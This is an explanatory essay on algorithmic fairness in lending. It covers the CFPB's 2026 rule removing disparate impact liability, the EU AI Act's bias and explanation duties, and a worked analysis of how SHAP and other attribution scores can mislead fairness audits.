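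The CFPB bases this change mainly on the credit statute's wording. Federal employment law forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on a protected ground. Both phrases refer to effects, and the Supreme Court relied heavily on such language in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, and the CFPB finds no comparable reference to effects in it.

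Regulation B had instead relied on congressional committee reports as the basis for disparate impact liability. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers this history too weak to support a form of liability that it does not find in the statute's text. It also worries that fear of disparate impact claims leads lenders to consider race or sex when designing policies, which could conflict with constitutional equal protection.

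The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of which opposed it. Some objectors pointed out that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote the credit statute. Others cited the statute's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They argued that this would make little sense if every violation were intentional. The CFPB replied that the provision may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

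Another part of *Inclusive Communities* is harder for the CFPB to distinguish. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgages and other property transactions covers disparate impact, even though that section also does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has no similar exemption. The statutes do differ in this way, but the Court explained its reading of the section only briefly, so it is hard to tell how much that reading depended on the exemption.

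The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed so without deciding.

Several objectors argued that the effects test matters most for automated credit models, because intent is especially hard to prove there. The CFPB responded that the test may burden AI developers and hold back models that could expand access to credit. It also regards the limit on liability as Congress's choice. This response doesn't resolve the objectors' practical concern, because a claimant may have no discriminatory intent to prove if a model learns a harmful pattern that nobody at the lender wanted or noticed.

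### Intentional proxies

The rule's new official comment preserves liability for neutral-looking criteria that work as proxies and that a lender has "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. The credit statute therefore still prohibits Model A if the lender chose the postcode to keep out group 1. As the CFPB reads it, the statute does not prohibit the model if the lender chose the postcode only because defaults were more common there, even though the approval ratio is 0.25 in both cases.

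Because of the word "advantaging", the rule also covers a lender that deliberately uses a postcode as a stand-in for group 1 to approve more of that group's members.

Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race or sex to test their own compliance, as Upstart's monitor did from names and locations. Others wanted it to state that statistical disparities alone can't prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined both requests. It thought the first needed guidance too detailed for a regulation, and it left the second to the courts. A claimant may therefore still offer a lender's poor approval ratio as evidence of intent.

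The rule also affects Model B, which openly favours group 1 in one postcode. US law lets for-profit lenders run "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. Under the old regulation, a lender with a suitable written plan could limit such a program to people who shared a protected characteristic, and might have tried to justify Model B this way. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a National Consumer Law Center press release, says the new rule bans some programs that address documented racial disparities.

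### Lawsuits and the liability that remains

Two nonprofit organisations and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, violates the statute and exceeds the agency's authority, and that the CFPB did not follow required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director. The National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs, says that neither the statute nor the case law had changed when the CFPB reversed its position.

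The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts.

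Other laws still allow disparate impact claims against some lenders. The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages and some other housing-related loans, but generally not to car loans, student loans or credit cards. A claimant may be able to rely on state law for those. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over allegations that included its underwriting model having unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

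Because these laws remain, some commenters expected the CFPB's rule to make little difference to banks. One predicted that it would barely change the structure of their compliance programs. That is plausible for a multistate bank with a large mortgage business, but less so for a company that makes only personal loans in a state without an effects test.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The 2026 rule leaves in place a separate duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles refused applicants to the lender's specific main reasons. Under Regulation B, it is not enough for a lender to say that an applicant failed to reach the required score or fell short of its internal standards. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, even if their connection with repayment is not obvious, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

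A credit model may lower someone's score for many reasons, so the lender needs a way to select the main ones. The official commentary to Regulation B describes two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. The lender may also use another method that gives similar results to either one.

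The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same applicant and model, and either reason would be acceptable. Suppose an applicant receives 20 points for income and 20 for length of credit history. People who only just qualified average 30 and 25, so compared with them, her largest shortfall is in income. All applicants average 25 and 35, so compared with them, her largest shortfall is in credit history.

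Neither answer shows whether the decision was fair. An applicant refused by Model A would learn that her postcode was the reason, but not that the model approved 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Model B would be more awkward for the lender. If it refused a group-0 applicant with a rent-payment record, a truthful explanation would have to include her group membership as well as her postcode, which would be written evidence of disparate treatment.

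### Bias checks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job candidates. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text of the Act, gives the definitions that determine who has which duties. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

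Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce the biases they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system.

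The Act does not specify which difference between groups to measure, or how large it must be to count as bias. Its list of definitions includes neither "bias" nor "fairness". An introductory recital describes fairness partly as avoiding discriminatory effects and unfair biases that EU or national law already prohibits. For the part of Article 10 that concerns discrimination, a provider therefore has to return to the directives and the CJEU's case law, which leave questions about comparators and justification unsettled.

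The provider of Model A, for instance, could report a gap of 60 percentage points across all applicants or no gap within any postcode. Article 10 does not specify which comparison to use.

### Sensitive data and the delay to 2027

A provider needs some information about ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but EU data protection law classes this information as a special category of personal data and tightly restricts its use. Article 10 of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

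Article 4a permits firms to use special-category data only where strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several conditions for providers of high-risk systems. For example, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can compare men with women without relying on Article 4a, but it would need the article or another legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

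The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including those in Articles 10, 13 and 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Article 4a applies before then, because the EU wanted providers to be able to search for bias lawfully while they prepare. A lender may therefore already be allowed to run a bias check that the AI Act does not yet require. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists both changes among the eight that firms should prioritise.

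The delay does not affect the discrimination directives. An applicant who believes that Model A discriminates against her ethnic group can sue now.

### The unfinished standard on bias

Technical standards are meant to supply some of the detail the Act omits. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised" standards for high-risk AI. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will review each published standard against the Act. If it approves the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

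The draft on bias, prEN 18283, has not reached that stage. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg public information site, lists it as under development, though a related standard on quality management came out in 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including asking a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts.

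According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft covers bias in data, bias that results from an algorithm's design, and bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by how they have specified the system. If the final standard relied heavily on the third category, a lender could influence its own test by choosing what to specify as unwanted. For example, it might specify only differences between applicants in the same postcode, and Model A would then pass. However, the scope is not limited to bias that firms consider unwanted, and the final text may set firmer requirements.

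*Standardised bias?* questions whether the standards bodies can settle such matters, on grounds of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Choosing which groups to compare is partly a legal and political decision, and technical committees have no special authority to make it. Even a completed standard would create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, so a lender could follow the standard exactly and still lose a discrimination case.

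### Explanations and human oversight in the EU

Several articles of the AI Act require some form of explanation. Under Article 13, providers must give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Where appropriate, this includes how well the system performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret and override the output. It mentions interpretation tools but does not prescribe one, so a provider could offer SHAP scores, a surrogate model or another tool.

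Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but does not have to show how the system treats other people. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk but does not mention Article 86, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

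EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of contrastive explanation. Such an explanation could help her challenge an error in her file, but it would not establish whether the credit check discriminated against a group.

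### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to a general duty of fairness. It would have required developers and deployers of AI systems used for important decisions, including loans and jobs, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected ground. Firms would therefore have had to consider effects on groups as well as the use of protected attributes, but because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, they would still have had to look to other discrimination laws for the standard.

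The duty never took effect because the legislature postponed it, then repealed it in May 2026. From January 2027, the replacement law requires notice, an explanation and human review. These duties concern individual decisions, so a lender could meet all three for every applicant whom Model A refuses without comparing the approval rates of the two groups.

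## Scores for the protected attribute and the idea that ignoring it is fair

Auditors who use feature attribution to check fairness usually compute a score for every input and treat a low score for sex or ethnic origin as a sign of fairness. An auditor who did this with the two lending models would pass Model A, which approves 80% of group 0 and only 20% of group 1, but would be concerned about Model B, whose approval rates are much closer together.

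*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues that ran this check on real US mortgage data. The study compared models that predict loan refusals, using Shapley values to measure how much race influenced each model's predictions. By that measure, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was fairer than logistic regression. The check doesn't work if a lender has left race out of the model's inputs, because race then has no score.

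An overall score can also hide strong effects on a few people. SHAP scores each prediction separately, and *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that analysts usually average the absolute values of a feature's scores to get its overall importance. If race moves the prediction by 1 point for 95 applicants and by 20 points for 5, the average is just under 2. According to Atif and Giudici, Babaei and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the mortgage data, where race appeared to have little influence in the full sample but a great deal among applications for large loans. Both the random forest and the logistic regression looked unfair for those applications.

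### How SHAP calculates a score

SHAP adapts a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. In SHAP, the contributors are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

SHAP works as if it revealed an applicant's details one at a time. At each step, it fills in the missing details from other people's data, calculates the model's average output, and attributes any change in that average to the detail just revealed. The size of the change depends on which details were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

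Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out input j, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The square brackets contain the change in average output when j also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the unknown inputs, and the calculations below use values drawn from the whole population.

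Take an applicant from group 1 who lives in postcode Z=1 and has a rent-payment record. Model B approves her, so its output is 1. With nothing known about her, the average output is 0.74, halfway between the approval rates of the two groups. The three inputs can appear in six orders:

| Details already known | Average output before her group is known | Average output after | Change | Number of orders |
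|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.74 | 0.80 | +0.06 | 2 |
| Postcode | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Rent record | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Postcode and rent record | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 2 |

In the last row, for example, Model B approves a Z=1 applicant with a rent record only if she is in group 1. Half the population is in group 1, so the average output is 0.50 when only her group is unknown. Her score for group membership is the average change over the six orders, (2 × 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.50) / 6, which is about +0.25. Her rent record also gets about +0.25, and her postcode gets about −0.25. Before rounding, the three scores add up to 0.26, the difference between her output of 1 and the average of 0.74.

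Under Model A, learning an applicant's group never changes the output, so every applicant's score for group membership is exactly 0. The mean absolute score over all 2,000 applicants is 0 for Model A and 0.15 for Model B.

LIME, another popular attribution method, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. Changing an applicant's group never changes Model A's decision, so LIME should also give group membership a score at or near zero.

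### Fairness through unawareness

A score of zero for the protected attribute is evidence of fairness only under fairness through unawareness, the view that a decision is fair if it does not use that attribute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any model that does not take the attribute as an input satisfies this definition automatically. An auditor who relies on attribution scores extends the idea to models that receive the attribute but do not use it.

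The best argument for unawareness is equal treatment. If two people have the same income, repayment history and address, a lender that ignores ethnicity will give them the same answer. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, links this consistency to Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. Model B violates this principle in postcode Z=1, where it refuses group-0 applicants who have a rent record. SHAP detects this and gives each of these applicants a score of about −0.36 for group membership.

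Unawareness also resembles the legal bans on differential treatment. A high score for ethnic origin in a lending model is a good reason to investigate direct discrimination in the EU or disparate treatment in the US. A low score is weaker evidence of compliance, because both bans also cover some proxies.

A lender that doesn't use ethnicity also has less reason to ask about it, and many applicants would rather keep it private. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. If the lender's auditors need ethnicity data, the lender can keep it separate from the data it uses for decisions.

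Unawareness is also practical, because a lender can apply it without first deciding how much past discrimination has affected each group or how large a correction would be appropriate.

### Personal choice or unjust circumstances

Binns uses the example of a bank to show how hard it can be to decide which cases are alike. In the bank's records, men have repaid loans more often than women. Suppose the bank learns that its clerks were more lenient with men who paid late, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. A man and a woman with the same recorded history may then not be equally reliable, because the woman had to overcome more to earn it. If the bank considers these causes of the difference unjust, it could adjust women's records before comparing them with men's, or it could aim for equal approval rates.

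If the bank instead believes that the difference results from personal choices, it can compare the records without adjusting them. Binns argues that comparing unadjusted records reflects this belief. The argument draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be worse off than others only because of their own choices, not because of circumstances beyond their control.

Applying Binns's argument to unawareness, Deck and colleagues argue that an auditor who treats a low score for a protected attribute as proof of fairness assumes that group differences in the other features come from personal choices and not structural injustice. An auditor who approved Model A because it ignores group membership would be making the same assumption. People in group 1 might live in Z=1 because they like the area or because landlords elsewhere refused to rent to them, and Model A's scores would be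 the same either way.

The criticism is strong against anyone who treats a low score as proof of fairness, but it doesn't apply to every defence of unawareness. A lender could accept that housing discrimination explains where people live and still think that governments, not banks, should correct it. Binns recognises political disagreement about how far decision-makers should be responsible for correcting inequalities they did not create. The lender would still have to defend its view, and an attribution score doesn't help it do so.

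### Attribution scores and approval rates

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, explain why a low score is different from demographic parity. They observe that a feature can be irrelevant in several senses. Unawareness requires that the model's output never change when only the feature changes, which depends on the model's formula alone. Demographic parity requires that the feature be statistically independent of the output across the population, which depends on the people as well as the formula.

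Model A has a score of 0 but an adverse impact ratio of only 0.25, so a score of 0 does not guarantee parity. A low score is not necessary for parity either. Model B has a high score and a much better ratio, though it falls short of full parity. If 75% of applicants in every group and postcode had a rent record, instead of 60%, Model B would reach parity by approving 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80% of group 1, the same as group 0.

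| Model | Average absolute score for group membership | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Model B if 75% of applicants had a rent record | 0.19 | 1.00 |

An auditor who ranked these three cases by their scores would put them in exactly the wrong order for demographic parity.

Ignoring the attribute guarantees parity if group membership is statistically independent of all the other inputs taken together. The model must then approve both groups at the same rate, which follows from a result that Raskutti and colleagues prove about independent features. For example, if half of each group lived in each postcode, Model A would approve 50% of both. Checking the inputs one by one is not enough, because two inputs can together reveal a person's group even if neither does so alone.

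Equal approval rates don't show that a model ignores the protected attribute, even when the inputs are independent. Suppose half of each group has a rent record, and a lender approves only group-0 applicants who have one and group-1 applicants who don't. The lender approves 50% of each group, yet every decision depends on the applicant's group.

### Redundant encoding

Few real datasets satisfy the independence condition, because other features usually carry some information about the protected attribute, as postcode does in the lending example. A common remedy for unfairness is to delete a suspect input and retrain the model. Atif and Giudici cite work by Hurlin and colleagues, who found that this does not necessarily restore fairness and may greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated inputs can take the place of the deleted one.

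Atif and Giudici's own results support the same conclusion. They designed their method for models that do not receive the protected attribute. They tested four types of model on US mortgage data, from logistic regression to a neural network, and for all four they rejected the hypothesis that prediction errors were distributed equally across protected groups. This shows that a disparity can persist across very different models, although the test does not measure demographic parity because it compares errors rather than approval rates.

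*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares a SHAP score with estimates of race's effect on mortgage refusals. SHAP attributed only 0.8 percentage points to race. The paper's causal analysis estimated a direct effect of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through features such as credit score and debt relative to income. An auditor who looked only at the SHAP score for race would have missed most of the estimated effect. However, the causal estimates depend on assumptions about which features race influences. The two methods also measure different things, since SHAP describes how a trained model uses its inputs, while the causal analysis is meant to explain the refusals themselves.

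### Different base rates

In the earlier example of equalised odds, 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay a loan. A lender that predicts repayment accurately will approve a larger share of the first group, even without knowing anyone's group. It could approve 80% of each by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but group membership would then affect its decisions and receive a score above zero.

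A lender could reach parity without using the protected attribute by approving everyone or choosing borrowers by lottery, but it would give up the benefit of predicting who will repay. In practice, parity, accuracy and unawareness conflict when the groups' repayment rates differ.

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports on credit models that appeared exceptionally fair by conventional measures. But SHAP showed that the main model relied heavily on demographic features, often more than on economic ones. The paper treats this as evidence of bias that the conventional measures missed. That conclusion is reasonable if the models should not use demographic features at all. If the standard is equal outcomes, the high SHAP scores do not contradict the conventional measures, since a model may need demographic features to produce equal outcomes.

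### Features that predict differently for each group

Ignoring a protected attribute can also make predictions less accurate for a particular group. This happens when the same feature value means different things for different groups, a problem known as differential validity.

Deck and colleagues use the example of predicting college success from standardised test scores. Students with more money can pay for coaching and retake the test. Suppose that, as a result, students from a poorer group with 1,200 points are as likely to graduate as students from a richer group with 1,300. A model that uses only the test score gives the same prediction for everyone with 1,200 points, so it will tend to underestimate the poorer group's chances of graduating and overestimate the richer group's. A model that also uses group membership can correct for the difference. Group membership will then have a substantial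 attribution score, and removing it from the model would bring the error back.

Binns discusses a similar correction. If a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's scores by an average of 100 points, it could treat a score of 1,500 from that group as equivalent to 1,600 from another. This would conflict with unawareness, and a rejected applicant with 1,550 points could complain that someone with 1,500 was admitted. The correction might also be unlawful, because it treats people differently on a protected ground.

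The same concern arises outside education. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that models can lose valuable information when developers exclude group membership. Danesi and colleagues, who work at the Italian bank UniCredit and an Italian university, recommend that developers first train a model on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that they do not overlook patterns in minority groups. They support this with a theoretical argument and a review of 33 papers, which do not establish how often the approach would make a real lending model fairer.

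### A test on hate-speech detectors

Attribution scores may still help auditors find unfair predictions, despite these limits on what the scores can prove. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this on models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They selected comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, choosing those that mentioned a race, gender or religion but contained no slurs about those groups. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and prompted three small chat models, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen.

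To measure unfairness in a single prediction, the researchers replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They then applied 16 variants of attribution methods, took the largest absolute score among the group words in each comment, and calculated its correlation with that change. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores tracked the unfairness perfectly.

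The correlation varied greatly by method. For race in the Civil Comments data, the best method for BERT was a form of occlusion, which hides a word and measures how much the output changes. It reached a correlation of 0.66, while KernelSHAP, a widely used way of estimating SHAP scores, reached 0.21. On the smaller Qwen model, the best method reached 0.32 and KernelSHAP 0.02. SHAP may do better in lending, because a typical loan application has far fewer inputs than a comment, but these results are a reason to test a method before relying on it.

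Even a modest correlation can help an auditor decide which cases to examine. Wang and colleagues used a gradient-based method to flag half of the smaller Qwen model's 4,000 predictions about race. Swapping the group words moved the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the others by 0.09. Asking the model whether its own answers were biased worked much worse. The model flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less sensitive to the swap than the rest.

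Attribution scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions they had modified to reduce bias. No attribution method consistently ranked the models as well as the swap test did on a separate set of comments. When the models were ranked by differences in error rates between groups, neither the attribution scores nor the fairness measures from that separate set predicted the final ranking better than chance. The researchers suggest that reducing a model's bias may also change how it distributes its attributions, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. An auditor choosing between Models A and B would have to make the same kind of comparison.

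The methods were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words. This substantially reduced differences between groups in the share of toxic comments that the models missed, for race, gender and religion, and many versions lost little or no accuracy. Earlier researchers had warned that such training might only hide bias from explanation methods. In this study, occlusion and most of the stronger gradient-based methods could still detect biased predictions after the training. However, methods based on attention, the weights a language model places on different words, became much less reliable.

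The study therefore supports using attribution to find individual predictions that depend on a named group, and to reduce that dependence. The swap test is based on unawareness, because it counts a prediction as unfair if it changes when only the group words change. The positive detection results show that some attribution methods can track that standard, which helps an auditor investigating differential treatment. They provide little evidence about proxies. For example, earlier research found that hate-speech detectors were biased against African-American English, and a comment in that dialect may contain none of the group words on the researchers' list.

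A small additional experiment tested whether explanations help people find biased predictions. Six annotators rated, for 48 comments about race, how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated with the swap test at 0.43 when they saw the best form of occlusion, 0.25 with KernelSHAP and −0.08 with the weakest method. The explanations they found easiest to understand produced a correlation of only 0.12. The annotators always saw an explanation before rating, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without one.

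## How attribution methods divide credit among correlated features

Every Shapley method has to choose how to fill in the details it treats as unknown, and Model A's score of zero for group membership depends on that choice. The two common ways of filling them in give different scores when features are correlated, as group and postcode are in the lending example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical classification of such methods, says this is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley analysis.

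### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Suppose we know only that an applicant belongs to group 1, and SHAP has to fill in her postcode. Interventional SHAP draws a postcode from all applicants, regardless of group. Half of them live in Z=1, so she has a 50% chance of getting that postcode. Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, draws only from applicants who share her known details, in this case her group. Since 80% of group 1 live in Z=1, her chance of getting that postcode rises to 80%.

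Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two definitions of the average output v(S). In slightly different notation, they are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\quad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

In these formulas, f is the model, x_S stands for the applicant's known details, and X_S̄ stands for the missing ones. The vertical bar means "given that". The rest of the Shapley formula is the same in both versions, and they give the same scores if the features are independent. The earlier scores for Models A and B use the interventional version.

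### Both scores for a refused applicant

Model A outputs 0, a refusal, for a group-1 applicant who lives in Z=1. The average output over all applicants is 0.50, so the scores for group and postcode, the only two features, must add up to −0.50.

| Details known | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Postcode Z=1 | 0 | 0 |
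| Both | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP versions differ only in the second row. Interventional SHAP pairs group 1 with postcodes from the whole population, and Model A approves half of those cases. Conditional SHAP uses only group 1's own postcodes, and Model A approves only the 20% of cases where Z=0.

Two features can appear in two orders, so each score is the average of two changes. The interventional scores are:

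$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.50-0.50)+(0-0)\bigr]=0$$

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.50)+(0-0.50)\bigr]=-0.50$$

The first bracket in each line is the change when the feature comes first, and the second is the change when it comes after the other feature. The conditional scores are:

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.20-0.50)+(0-0)\bigr]=-0.15$$

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.50)+(0-0.20)\bigr]=-0.35$$

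Conditional SHAP has moved 0.15 of the attribution from postcode to group. *RelShap* (2026) describes a similar transfer in a model that adds two features, where the second can be calculated from the first. When the method accounts for this relationship, half of the second feature's score moves to the first, and the total stays the same.

The same rule refuses a group-0 applicant in Z=1. Interventional SHAP gives her the same scores as her neighbour, 0 and −0.50. Conditional SHAP gives her +0.15 for group and −0.65 for postcode, because most of group 0 is approved, so her refusal is more surprising.

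For a model that ignores group, the conditional score in this two-feature calculation is half the difference between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. For group 1, that is (0.20 − 0.50) / 2, or −0.15. The score therefore gives an auditor no information beyond what is in the approval counts.

The conditional score for group also depends on which other features the auditor includes. Suppose the lender's file also records each applicant's nearest branch, and each postcode has one branch. Model A does not use the branch, but including it in the calculation shrinks the group score from −0.15 to −0.10. Postcode and branch now get −0.20 each. The lender's decisions haven't changed, so an auditor who sets a fixed limit on the group score could pass or fail the same model depending on the list of features.

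### True to the model or true to the data

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional averages. Because these are hard to estimate, they approximated them by assuming that features were independent, which produces interventional scores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the interventional version should have been the definition, not just an approximation.

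The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model that copies its first input and ignores its second, in data where the two inputs are always equal. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between the inputs, while interventional SHAP gives it all to the first. They consider the equal division a mistake because changing the second input would never change the output.

Interventional attribution methods treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how those features affect each other in the world. If someone changes the group field in Model A's software, the applicant still lives in Z=1 and the lender still refuses her. An interventional score of zero for group therefore describes only the software. Group membership may still have affected where she lives, and finding out would require a causal model of the applicants.

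Janzing and colleagues also tested interventional and conditional SHAP on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. They defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, and the interventional scores came closer. But Chen and colleagues show that, for a linear model, this formula is the interventional score. The experiment could hardly have favoured conditional SHAP, so it illustrates the argument without independently supporting it.

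Critics of interventional SHAP object that it combines details from different people and can produce cases that never occur, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional scores in risk management for this reason. The objection matters little for Model A, because people from both groups live in both postcodes, but it matters more for a real credit model with dozens of related inputs.

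Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional scores are best for every purpose. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they give credit only to features the model uses. Conditional scores also reflect correlations among the features, which makes them "true to the data".

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lending platform. They ranked each applicant's features by each type of score, then followed each ranking, changing up to ten features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is useful evidence about which features affect the model's output, though real applicants can't change some of them, such as age.

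In the second experiment, the researchers used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated set and leave out the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they gave some credit to relevant genes that the model had left out. Interventional scores did about as well when the researchers used a model that spread weight across correlated genes, and this approach took seconds instead of hours.

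Later work has looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional question but restricts it to realistic combinations of features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the effect of the model from the effect of correlations, so that a user can see both. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a third version clearest, although it draws every missing feature separately, which breaks even more correlations and makes unrealistic cases more common.

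### What the two versions reveal about the lending models

Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP scores could help detect hidden bias by showing that a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers removed. They trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey, without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit, because it was correlated with features in the model, such as waist circumference. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

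Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model does not use should get any credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some see it as an advantage when a method credits such a feature, while others find this paradoxical.

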